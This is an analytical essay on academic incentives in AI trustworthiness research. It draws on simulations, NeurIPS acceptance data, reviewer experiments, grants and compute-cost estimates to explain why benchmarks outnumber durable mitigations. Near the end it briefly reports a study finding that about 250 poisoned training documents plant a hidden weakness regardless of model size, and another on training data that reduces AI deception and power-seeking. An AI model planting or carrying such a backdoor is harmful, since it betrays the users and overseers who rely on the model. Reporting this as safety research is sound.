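Rewards can shape a field even when researchers don't pursue them. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories whose members never cheat or plan their careers. Each laboratory puts a certain level of effort into its methods. More effort produces fewer false findings but takes longer. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. Old laboratories close, and each new one inherits its methods, with small changes, from the most successful laboratory in a random sample.

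In the model in "The Natural Selection of Bad Science", a careful laboratory, with the starting level of effort, begins a study in 62.5% of periods and gets a false positive from 5% of false hypotheses. A careless laboratory, with minimal effort, begins a study in every period and gets a false positive from 67% of them. If one hypothesis in ten is true and 80% of true ones give a positive result, about 36% of the careful laboratory's published findings are false, compared with 88% of the careless one's. But the careless laboratory publishes about 0.68 findings per period and the careful one only 0.08, so careless methods spread.

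In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories' effort eventually fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for having a finding fail to replicate was 100 times the reward for a new finding. This happened because a few careless laboratories escaped detection and published the most.

Smaldino and McElreath's model contains no benchmarks or mitigations. If benchmarks are assumed to be quicker to produce, the model predicts that groups which write them will train more of the next generation, even if nobody chooses benchmark work for career reasons. Without that assumption, it predicts hasty work of both kinds: mitigations that fail re-tests and benchmarks with faulty items. It therefore explains poor durability better than it explains a surplus of benchmarks. Its real-world evidence also comes from the social, behavioural and biological sciences, where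 studies' average chance of detecting a small effect was 24% and did not improve over six decades.

A related simulation, *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), found that risky research becomes more likely to spread as the reward for success grows. If developing durable mitigations is risky, larger rewards for success should help, though it may take years to identify which mitigations have succeeded.

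In Kleinberg and Oren's model, researchers choose projects deliberately, knowing each project's importance and difficulty, and those who succeed at the same project share the credit. In a hypothetical example, two researchers can each write a benchmark, which is certain to succeed and worth 1 unit of credit, or attempt a mitigation, which is worth 4 but has a 10% chance of success. If both write the benchmark, each gets 0.5. Switching to the mitigation would bring an expected 0.4, so neither switches. Yet if one did, the community's expected gain would rise from 1 to 1.4.

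If the credit for a successful mitigation rises from 4 to 6, one researcher expects 0.6 units of credit from working on it and switches, while the other stays with the benchmark and gets the full unit. The mitigation's importance is still 4, so the community has to over-reward it to get the best division of labour. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), the model's main finding is that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges so that someone takes them on.

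Researchers share credit in this model, so each new benchmark on the same subject brings its creators less, until a mitigation becomes the better choice. This should limit any surplus of benchmarks. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) likewise assumes that a scientist's best choice depends on what others choose. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation lacks this limit because every new finding earns the same, however many others there are.

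Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, add reviewers. Authors do either exploratory work or work designed for acceptance, and reviewers either check claims carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. If x is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick, then

authors' gain from aiming for acceptance = α + βy

reviewers' gain from quick reviewing = γ + κx

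When α and γ are negative but β and κ are large enough to outweigh them, aiming for acceptance is advantageous only once quick reviewing is common, and vice versa. With α = −1 and β = 2, for instance, aiming for acceptance is advantageous once more than half of reviews are quick. The community can then settle into either careful or superficial habits under the same rules. A small reform may fail because it doesn't change enough people's behavior at once. This might help explain why security and machine-learning conferences differ, but it doesn't by itself favor benchmarks over mitigations, since a quickly written mitigation that beats a familiar competitor is as much "designed for acceptance" as a quick benchmark. Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers and present the model as a warning, not a forecast.

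### Why nobody gets paid for upkeep

Maintenance has a different problem, which is that a working benchmark or mitigation is a public good that everyone can use whether or not they help maintain it. Suppose a change in a software library breaks a benchmark's code, and repairing it would take the creator 20 hours and save each of 100 users, including the creator, three hours. The repair would save the field 300 hours, but the creator would save only three and couldn't publish the result. These numbers are also invented, but most others would still leave a gap between public and private benefit.

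Smaldino and McElreath describe rigorous science as a public good and doubt that cooperation alone can sustain it, because rigor produces knowledge, while careers depend on publications. Liu and colleagues cite an older economic theory with the same implication, which holds that when an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers neglect the others. Conferences give credit for papers but seldom for repairs. The many stale code repositories in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* are consistent with this account, as is Chu and colleagues' finding that frequently updated benchmarks had no detectable advantage in citations.

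The theory predicts that benchmarks and mitigations will both be neglected, mitigations more so because they are harder to adapt to new models. A company can solve this by maintaining a method for its own benefit, as Google does with private training for its keyboard, but academic mitigations without a commercial use have no such sponsor.

### The case for benchmarks

Measurement may have to come before mitigation, because without a good test nobody can tell whether a mitigation works. A bad test can make a weak method look successful, as happened with the debiasing of word embeddings. Other groups can also reuse a benchmark. Once BBQ existed, any group with a debiasing method could test it on BBQ, as Ma and colleagues did, instead of writing thousands of questions.

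Zhang considers a version of this argument for attacks, which says that defences are premature until researchers understand the threats, and that more attack research can also show that some threats are weaker than people thought. Zhang replies that researchers mapped the threats in several areas years ago, and that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. The first reply is persuasive, but the second is weaker because a gap in numbers can widen while the proportions stay the same. For example, 50 attacks and 40 defences differ by 10, while 100 and 80 differ by 20. New models also bring new threats, so researchers may never finish mapping the field as a whole.

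Another objection is that there are already enough defence papers and too few people turning them into working products. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, but argues that defences which exist only inside companies don't add to shared knowledge. The paper therefore widens its proposal to include engineering, deployment and the maintenance of benchmarks.

Academics also have an advantage as judges. A company has an interest in good scores for its own models and may distrust a test written by a rival, but university researchers can write one that several companies accept. Auditors and regulators need such measures to enforce any standard. This independence is only partial in practice, since more than half of the safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued had an industry author. Outsiders can still write tests for closed models, even though they cannot repair those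 models.

Shared tests have a strong record in machine learning as a whole. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google (2021) credit them with "incredible progress and breakthroughs", because they let a whole community compete on the same task. They also showed that the winner can depend on which tasks are chosen. When they ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tests from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, six different models came first at least once. A popular safety benchmark could therefore direct a great deal of effort towards the wrong failure.

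When safety benchmarks were still rare, some people wanted more of them written for academics to solve. In a discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a commenter proposed that the AI safety community create "the ImageNet Challenge of AI Alignment" and leave academics to solve it. ImageNet is the collection of labelled pictures used in a contest that transformed image recognition after a university group won it with a neural network in 2012. The proposal assumed that academics are best at solving well-defined problems. Another participant doubted this, arguing that the pressure to publish leads academics to pick small problems they can finish quickly.

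Others called for many more safety benchmarks and expected academic incentives to produce too few. They argued that creating a benchmark is risky, especially for a junior researcher, because only a few become influential, and that improving the score on an established one is a safer way to gain recognition. This is almost the reverse of the argument from cost, and both sound plausible without actual figures for the time, risk and credit involved.

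The number of new safety datasets rose sharply after 2022. Long-standing academic incentives alone can't explain such a sudden change. The datasets track at NeurIPS may have made benchmarks more rewarding, but ChatGPT is probably the larger cause, because it gave researchers a widely used product with many failures to measure.

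## What reviewers and funders reward

From 2021 to 2023, the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track accepted a clearly larger share of submissions than the main track. By 2024, its acceptance rate was no longer higher.

### Acceptance rates since 2021

| Year | Datasets track | Main track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 174 of 484 (36.0%) | 2,334 of 9,122 (25.6%) |
| 2022 | 163 of 447 (36.5%) | 2,671 of 10,411 (25.7%) |
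| 2023 | 322 of 987 (32.6%) | 3,218 of 12,343 (26.1%) |
| 2024 | 460 of 1,820 (25.3%) | 4,037 of 15,671 (25.8%) |
| 2025 | no acceptance count | 5,290 of 21,575 (24.5%) |

The datasets track's first-year figures come from Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. The others come from the conference's yearly fact sheets, NeurIPS (2022), NeurIPS (2023), NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS (2025), except for the main track's 2022 figures. For those figures, the table uses an independent tally, Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, because that year's fact sheet gives overall acceptance as 20%, while its own counts (2,905 papers accepted out of 9,634) work out at 30%.

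In the first two years of the NeurIPS datasets track, a submission there was about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as one to the main track. If authors resubmit until they succeed and the odds stay the same, the datasets track's 36% acceptance rate means 2.8 submissions on average and the main track's 25.6% means 3.9, so benchmark authors saved about one round of rejection and revision. That saving made a real difference to how many papers they could publish per year, but it no longer existed in 2024. Any advantage that benchmarks had at NeurIPS that year must have come from something else, such as shorter projects.

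A higher acceptance rate can come from better papers as well as from lenient reviewers. Vanschoren and Yeung's track took submissions in two rounds in 2021 to allow early feedback. In 2022 it gave authors longer to reply to reviewers, and according to NeurIPS (2022), this let many of them improve their papers substantially. The early submissions may also have been better to begin with, since a new track with no reputation attracts people who care about the subject.

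The main track isn't purely for methods either, because NeurIPS let authors submit dataset and benchmark papers there. This probably makes little difference to its acceptance rate. If a tenth of the main track's 2023 submissions were benchmark papers and 32.6% of them were accepted, as in the datasets track, the rate for everything else would be 25.4%, compared with 26.1% for the whole track.

Authors seem to have responded to acceptance rates when choosing a track, except in 2022. Submissions to the datasets track grew much faster than those to the main track in 2023 (121% against 19%) and again in 2024. In 2025, after the acceptance rates had converged, main-track submissions grew faster, rising by 38%, while growth in the datasets track slowed sharply. Stricter data-hosting rules introduced that year may also have put some people off the datasets track. In 2022, submissions to the new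 track fell by 8%, even though authors knew it had accepted 36% of papers in its first year.

### Higher scores and relative ranking

In 2025, the chairs of the NeurIPS datasets track reported that dataset submissions are less often fundamentally "technically incorrect" than papers about methods. Reviewers may find an error in a proof or an algorithm that doesn't work as claimed, but they less often find a fatal mistake in a dataset, even if its questions are dull or badly chosen. The chairs also found judging a dataset's value highly subjective, since one that fills a gap in a small research area may be as valuable as one on a popular problem. They thought these two features could push scores up and bunch them together.

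If NeurIPS accepted every paper above a fixed score, this would give benchmarks an advantage. The track instead asks its senior area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, to rank the papers in their group against one another. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a ranking unchanged:

rank of (score + c) among (all scores + c) = rank of score among all scores

Suppose four dataset papers score 4.8, 4.6, 4.5 and 4.4, while four methods papers score 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. A cut-off of 4.4 for both tracks would admit all four dataset papers and one methods paper. If each track instead accepted its top quarter, one paper of each kind would get in.

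The ranking doesn't do this alone, because someone still has to decide how far down the list to accept papers. For two years running, the chairs had aimed to align the track's standards with the main track's, and they cited the two tracks' similar acceptance rates in 2024 as a first step. In 2025 they also required senior area chairs to write a detailed case for any paper ranked below the track's average score of 4.25. They had used relative rankings in 2024 too, but in a live meeting and without a form.

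Bunched scores also make the ranking depend more on luck or on the senior area chair's own taste. When the first and fourth papers in a group are 0.4 points apart, one generous reviewer can change their order. Benchmark authors avoid fatal technical errors but depend more on somebody finding their subject important.

### The 2025 survey

After announcing its decisions for 2025, the NeurIPS datasets track ran an anonymous survey, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Of the reviewers, 77% said the datasets were easy to access and around 10% had difficulties, mostly with broken links and very large files. Eleven percent had not inspected the data and judged the submission from the paper alone.

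About 17 of the 155 reviewers who responded (11%) said they had not looked at the data. Fewer than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and those who did were probably more diligent than the rest. If reviewers who looked at the data were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, the true share who skipped it would be about 20%. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit skipping it, even anonymously.

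Published benchmarks often contain ambiguous questions or wrong answers, which a reviewer can't notice without opening the benchmark. But this doesn't show that benchmarks are reviewed less strictly than mitigations. To check a mitigation as thoroughly, a reviewer would have to run its code and perhaps retrain a model. The survey has no figure for how many main-track reviewers do that, but it is probably far below 89%.

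Among the authors, 58% agreed that the track's new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect and 25% (about 213 people) thought review quality needed to improve. Some in the last group complained that reviewers cared more about methodological novelty than about real-world impact, but NeurIPS doesn't report how many. The group's other complaints included AI-generated feedback and reviewers who hardly took part in discussions.

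These authors already knew whether their papers had been accepted, which may have influenced their answers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), an earlier study at NeurIPS 2022, invited authors, reviewers and the more senior meta-reviewers to rate the reviews of submitted papers. Authors favoured reviews that recommended accepting their own work, even after the study adjusted for the length and quality of the review, and this bias appeared in every criterion they rated. So having a paper accepted may partly explain the 58%, and having one rejected may partly explain the complaint about novelty. NeurIPS does not report how many of the 851 had papers accepted or how many authors it invited.

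If reviewers do favor novelty, that would hurt durable work on both benchmarks and mitigations. An improved version of the bias benchmark BBQ, or a careful port of an old debiasing method to new models, might help users more than something original would, but a reviewer looking for novelty would mark both down.

The written instructions for 2026 are more generous. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in the track, since renamed Evaluations & Datasets, that originality doesn't require an entirely new method, and that exposing failures or evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. A benchmark paper doesn't have to beat a baseline, an existing result used for comparison. But reviewers should ask whether the paper deals adequately with saturation, whether another team could re-run the test, and whether the benchmark fills a meaningful gap.

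Readers will want to know whether a mitigation such as BMBI does better than what they already have, so no written rule could exempt it from that comparison.

### Two committees for the same papers

How much of any acceptance rate is luck? In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions, 170 papers, to two separate committees. Four papers dropped out before the process was complete. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the results for the other 166:

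| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. The two organisers had predicted 25% and 20%, so this was not far from what they expected. It sounds tolerable until one looks only at the accepted papers. Committee 1 accepted 43, and committee 2 rejected 21 of those. When both committees accept about the same number of papers, the relation is

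share of accepted papers that would change = (share of disagreements ÷ 2) ÷ acceptance rate

which gives (26% ÷ 2) ÷ 26%, or about half. Still, the committees did much better than a lottery. If each had drawn its list by lot, they would have agreed on about 11 acceptances, and they agreed on 22.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was about five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that two committees again reviewed about 10% of submissions (882 papers) and disagreed on 23%. Rerunning the process would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers, so growth had not made reviewing noticeably more arbitrary. The analysis also suggests that making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary. This may apply to the datasets track, which became much more selective between 2022 and 2024.

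These experiments compare committees' decisions with each other, not with a standard of which papers deserved acceptance, so they do not measure whether reviewers prefer benchmarks. Two committees could agree on every paper while sharing a bias against mitigations, or disagree often without either being biased.

Chance can still affect what people choose to work on. In 2014, committee 2 accepted 22 (18%) of the 123 papers that committee 1 had rejected, although the papers had not been revised. Committee 2's acceptance rate was 26% for newly submitted papers and 51% for papers that committee 1 had accepted.

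These figures allow a rough estimate of whether rigour leads to more accepted papers. Suppose a group has a mitigation that would probably be rejected, and another year of testing would turn it into a paper of the kind that committee 1 accepted. After that year, the group can expect 0.51 acceptances from submitting it. If it instead submits the mitigation as it is and spends the year writing two ordinary papers, it can expect 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.70. If the extra testing takes only as long as writing one ordinary paper, the comparison is 0.51 against 0.44, which favours testing. One committee's verdict is a poor measure of quality, so these numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but they show that the result depends on how long careful testing takes. The calculation is the same whether the group's quick papers are benchmarks or mitigations.

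### Controlled studies of reviewers

To find out whether reviewers have a preference, researchers need to change one feature of a paper and leave the rest alone. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes a randomised experiment that did this for resubmission. The researchers collected 19 anonymised preprints from various areas of machine learning and recruited novice reviewers through a genuine selection exercise for ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They controlled what reviewers learned about whether a paper was a resubmission, and found a bias against resubmissions.

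This evidence bears only indirectly on durable mitigations. A method that needs several rounds of testing may be submitted to several conferences, and it will be at a disadvantage if reviewers learn of its earlier rejections. The same is true of a benchmark that needed rewriting. The reviewers were also beginners, and experienced ones may behave differently.

Novelty, negative results and replication matter more here, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on how machine-learning reviewers treat them, only opinion. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) advises reviewers to ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, it argues that reviewers should prefer a paper that reports one simple idea that improved performance and two that failed over a paper that combines all three, gets the same improvement and never tests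 which idea was responsible.

The advice that reviewers shouldn't penalize papers for reporting a method's flaws suggests that some reviewers do, though this is only the impression of two or more experienced readers, not a measurement. This applies to mitigations, because authors who expect to lose points for reporting that a debiasing method shifted other biases have a reason not to check for those shifts.

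The missing evidence that would help most is a set of acceptance rates for benchmark and mitigation papers of matched quality. Equal overall rates, such as those of 2024, can hide unequal treatment. In this invented example, reviewers accept benchmarks more readily at both levels of quality:

| | Share of strong papers | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
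| Benchmarks | 20% | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| Mitigations | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The opposite bias could just as easily produce the same totals. The higher rates in the early years are ambiguous in the same way, and they cover all of machine learning, not only trustworthiness research.

Outsiders can't easily check whether NeurIPS favors benchmark papers over mitigation papers of equal quality. The conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but reviews of rejected papers become public only if their authors opt in, and few do. Paper Copilot lists 201 public rejections for the 2024 main track, fewer than 2% of the more than 11,600 submissions that were not accepted, and authors who opt in are hardly typical. NeurIPS has the complete records and could ask independent readers to grade a sample of benchmark and mitigation papers without knowing the decisions, then compare the acceptance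 rates at each grade. But the readers would have to decide when a benchmark and a mitigation are equally good, and benchmark and mitigation researchers would probably disagree about that.

### Prizes and grants

Papers in the datasets track have won conference awards at a higher rate than main-track papers. From 2022 to 2024, they won five best-paper or outstanding-paper awards from 3,254 submissions, or one in about 650. Main-track papers won 21, counting runners-up, from roughly 38,400 submissions, or one in about 1,830. The difference comes mostly from giving a small track its own prizes, and it is unlikely to sway many people because the chance of winning is tiny in either track.

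In 2023, NeurIPS gave awards to trustworthiness research in both its main and benchmark tracks. The benchmark award went to DecodingTrust, which tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxicity, stereotypes, privacy leaks and other failures. DPO, a preference-training method, was a runner-up in the main track. One of the two outstanding main-track papers introduced a way to audit differentially private training by training a single model, where standard methods need hundreds. This audit helps people check whether a mitigation works as claimed, though it is neither a benchmark nor a mitigation itself.

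Some funders have paid for benchmarks directly. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, called for proposals for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can do consequential work in the real world. Much of the resulting work would fall outside trustworthiness research because it would measure capability. SafeBench, a competition opened in March 2024 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was closer to the subject. It offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

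Mitigations have attracted larger sums. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Single grants could reach £1 million, several times SafeBench's total prize money. The project also invited proposals on benchmark design, so the £15 million was not reserved for mitigations.

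Three calls are too few to show where most of the money goes, and their forms of payment differ too much to compare the totals directly. A grant pays for salaries and computing before anyone knows whether the idea works, while a prize pays afterwards and so suits groups that can finish the work on other funds. Prizes also suit benchmarks better than mitigations, because judges can inspect a finished set of questions within a few months of the deadline but would have to wait for the next few generations of models to see whether a mitigation lasts.

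Open Philanthropy's call in November 2023 and the later SafeBench competition may have added to the supply of benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, but they came too late to have started the boom. The number of new safety datasets had already jumped in 2023, and nearly all of that year's datasets must have been under way before November.

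## What academic groups can afford to compute

Another common explanation for a surplus of benchmarks is that academics can afford to test models but not to retrain them.

In a benchmark study, each model answers every prompt, and then a program, a person or another model scores the answers. A group that owns no hardware can do this by paying developers for each token their models read and write.

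A mitigation study often involves fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The researchers try several settings. Because one good result may be luck, they then repeat the training with different random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the data. They also train ablations (versions with one part of the method removed) and at least one version that uses a rival method. They test every version for the failure they want to reduce and for damage to other abilities. To show that the method is general, they repeat all this on other models.

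Mitigations that need no training, such as a debiasing prompt, avoid most of this expense. Testing such a prompt costs little more than running a benchmark with and without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a group runs 1,000 prompts on ten models, under these assumptions:

- Each prompt is 200 tokens long and each answer 500.
- Every model costs as much as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in October 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives that price as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.
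- A judge model at the same price reads 1,000 tokens for each answer, including the scoring instructions, and writes 100.

answers = 10 × (0.2 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $10) = $52.50

scoring = 10 × (1 × $1.25 + 0.1 × $10) = $22.50

The total is $75. Now suppose another group fine-tunes one open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

- The training data are 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and the model goes through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens.
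- Training takes six calculations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb.
- The group uses A100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) made by Nvidia. Each can do 310 trillion calculations per second but manages 40% of that in practice.
- There are 25 training runs. Ten are for choosing settings, and the other 15 are for the full method, three ablations and one rival, with three seeds each.
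- Testing adds an eighth to the time of each run.
- An hour on one GPU costs $1.86. This follows from a price in Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), *$100K or 100 Days*, of about $650,000 to reserve eight A100s from Amazon for five years.

training hours per run = 6 × 8 billion × 150 million ÷ (0.4 × 310 trillion × 3,600) = 16.1

total = 25 × 16.1 × 1.125 = about 454 GPU-hours, or $840

The mitigation study costs about 11 times as much as the benchmark study. Its cost rises in proportion to the size of the model:

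| Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost | Multiple of the benchmark's $75 | A100s needed to hold the model in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 57 | $105 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 454 | $840 | 11 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 3,970 | $7,360 | 98 | 14 |
| 405 billion | 22,960 | $42,600 | 568 | 81 |

The last column assumes 80 gigabytes per GPU and 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which is typical when training updates the whole model. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory.

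Other reasonable assumptions would change the gap a lot. If the ten models reason at length and write 5,000 tokens per answer, the benchmark study costs $525. If they all cost as much as Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, it costs about $430 even with short answers. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that a university could buy an eight-GPU machine for less than $200,000. If the university kept it busy for five years, each GPU-hour would cost at most $0.57 before electricity and staff, and the 8-billion-parameter study would cost about $260, less than the benchmark study on the expensive models.

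Neither total includes people's time, which probably costs much more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of authors in which the median project had four contributors and took 123 days. A group with four A100s could finish all 25 runs in under five days. The price of computing is a poor reason to avoid mitigations at this model size, but it becomes a serious one at 70 billion parameters.

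### What academics have had to work with

In 2023 and 2024, most academics had access to only a few GPUs. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covered companies as well as universities, found that 62% of participants had fewer than eight GPUs and that 57% had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing power. Fifteen participants, or 6.6%, had access to 86% of all the GPUs reported in the survey.

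Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more from cloud companies. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them and train small ones. Some waited two or three days for a turn, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not link several machines for one job.

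The group then measured how long it would take to train existing models from scratch on such hardware. With efficient settings, four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice as much GPU time. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days.

Companies had meanwhile taken over the training of large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined models that used more computing than three quarters of their contemporaries. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams. The gap has not closed since. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in *US should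 help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026), found that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models it tracked for 2025.

Besiroglu and colleagues also expected academics to do less critical evaluation of large models. The surge in academic safety datasets after 2022 doesn't fit that forecast well, though a dataset is only one form of scrutiny. It fits better with the idea that academics could still afford to test large models but no longer to train them.

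In a more direct test, Hao and colleagues collected 6,517 papers on language models and similar large models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used an OpenAI model to extract details from each. The median for accepted papers was four GPUs. The number did not differ significantly between papers introducing datasets or benchmarks and those introducing algorithms. Only studies that trained models from scratch used significantly more.

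This is evidence against the explanation, but it has a large gap. Only about 17% of the papers gave a number of GPUs, and a benchmark study that buys all its model answers from developers has none to report, so the cheapest benchmark studies are probably missing. Papers also understate how many GPUs the research used. Hao and colleagues had both the stated number and the first author's recollection for 140 papers. For 46% of these, the first author recalled using more GPUs than the paper stated, in some cases for experiments the paper left out.

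Limited hardware doesn't stop academics from proposing methods. In the same sample, algorithms were the main contribution of 47.4% of the papers, and datasets or benchmarks of at most 19.4%. About three-quarters of the papers came from academia. Even if every paper from elsewhere introduced an algorithm, academics would still have written about 1,430 algorithm papers, more than the roughly 1,260 dataset and benchmark papers in the whole sample. However, these figures cover far more than trustworthiness research.

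### Public computers

Governments have started to provide academics with much larger machines. According to the British government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, the country's AI Research Resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. The government plans to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Newcomers can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months. That would cover 22 of the 8-billion-parameter studies above or two of the 70-billion ones. It would probably cover more, because Isambard-AI's chips are faster than A100s. Larger grants of 50,000 to 150,000 hours would have covered the 405-billion study, but applications closed in January 2026.

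Demand for compute is growing quickly. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation that found 43 universities had run 414 projects. Capacity was sufficient in the first phase, but demand has begun to reach its limits. Start-ups compete for the same machines. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports requests for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even with every chip running continuously.

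In the United States, a national resource that opened as a pilot in January 2024 is becoming permanent (GovExec, 2026). The National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, 2026). In August 2026, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional hubs. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity*, describes a plan to spend about that sum on roughly 1,100 GPUs. At that price, the $100 million for hubs would buy about 4,400 GPUs for the whole country, with nothing left for staff or buildings. Australian academics have had to turn to private facilities because public supercomputers are overstretched, according to *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

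British compute grants come as GPU-hours, which researchers can use to train an open-weight model but not to pay for queries to a closed one. The grants therefore help mitigation studies more than many benchmark studies. If a GPU shortage is holding mitigations back, British universities should have started publishing relatively more of them after Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. Nobody seems to have counted yet, and a year is a short time for such a change to show up in conference papers.

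### When testing costs more than training

If academics choose benchmarks because testing is cheap, they should produce fewer benchmarks where testing has become expensive. Tests of AI agents are a good way to check this. An agent may read files, run commands and revise its work many times before it finishes a task, so one task can use far more tokens than a single question.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees. Running ten agents would cost about $8,000, more than the 70-billion-parameter mitigation study above cost. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a programming test, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a $4,936 evaluation of six leading models over 1,800 attempts at robot control tasks.

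Cheaper tokens have not made benchmarks cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The overall cost of running a benchmark still stayed level or rose, because newer models are often larger and write more before they answer. The group thinks these costs burden small academic teams and have helped private testing firms grow. Tokens are also only part of the problem. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reported that the simulated websites and users that agents interact with took up 34% of the running time on one benchmark and 41% on another.

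In July 2026, safety testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that good tests of models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, partly because of computing costs and partly because of the price of test material. One testing company wanted to write a harder test using undisclosed software flaws and found that each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this is a general pattern, because testing better models requires harder questions, which few experts can write.

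It is unclear whether benchmark work has fallen as a result. Submissions to the NeurIPS datasets track grew in 2025, though the track covers every kind of benchmark. Some researchers have responded by making tests cheaper to run. *EarlyEval* uses an agent's first steps to predict whether it will succeed, and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. *AgentCE-Bench* uses simpler environments.

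If academic groups produced fewer benchmarks, they would not necessarily produce more mitigations, because researchers trying to make agents safer need the same tests. Running all 25 trained versions from the worked example through an $800 set of agent benchmarks would cost $20,000, far more than training them. A group could save money by testing only the final version or by running the model on its own GPUs, but expensive tests make both benchmark and mitigation research harder.

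### From small models to large ones

A group without the hardware for large models can develop a mitigation on a small one and hope that it transfers to larger ones. COLM, a conference on language models, asks reviewers to be open to such work. In its guidelines, which Hao and colleagues reproduce, COLM acknowledges that some small-scale results won't hold at a larger scale but says that others will, and it asks the programme committee to "make a bet on them".

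The evidence on transfer to larger models is mixed. BMBI, the debiasing method tested on BBQ, worked better on the larger of its two models, but both are tiny by current standards. Certified defences against altered images have often failed to scale.

The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a safety study on Isambard-AI by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, on how many harmful documents an attacker must slip into training data to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The attack therefore transfers from small models to large ones, but a defence may not, because a filter for a larger model would have to find about 250 documents among many more harmless ones.

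In the other study, Geodesic Research trained models from scratch on data that included invented stories and articles about AI. Examples of well-behaved AI reduced deception and power-seeking, with a strong effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments, though the Bristol account doesn't include the results. This is one way a company can try a small group's method at a scale the group could not afford.

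Academics could do more of these checks themselves. A group could complete all 25 runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, then train only the finished method on a 70-billion-parameter model, with three seeds. Those three runs would cost about $880, roughly as much as the whole small study. Getting 14 linked GPUs is a bigger obstacle than the money. At eight GPUs per machine, the job needs two machines working together, which many of the academics surveyed in 2024 did not have.

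### Help from AI with the programming

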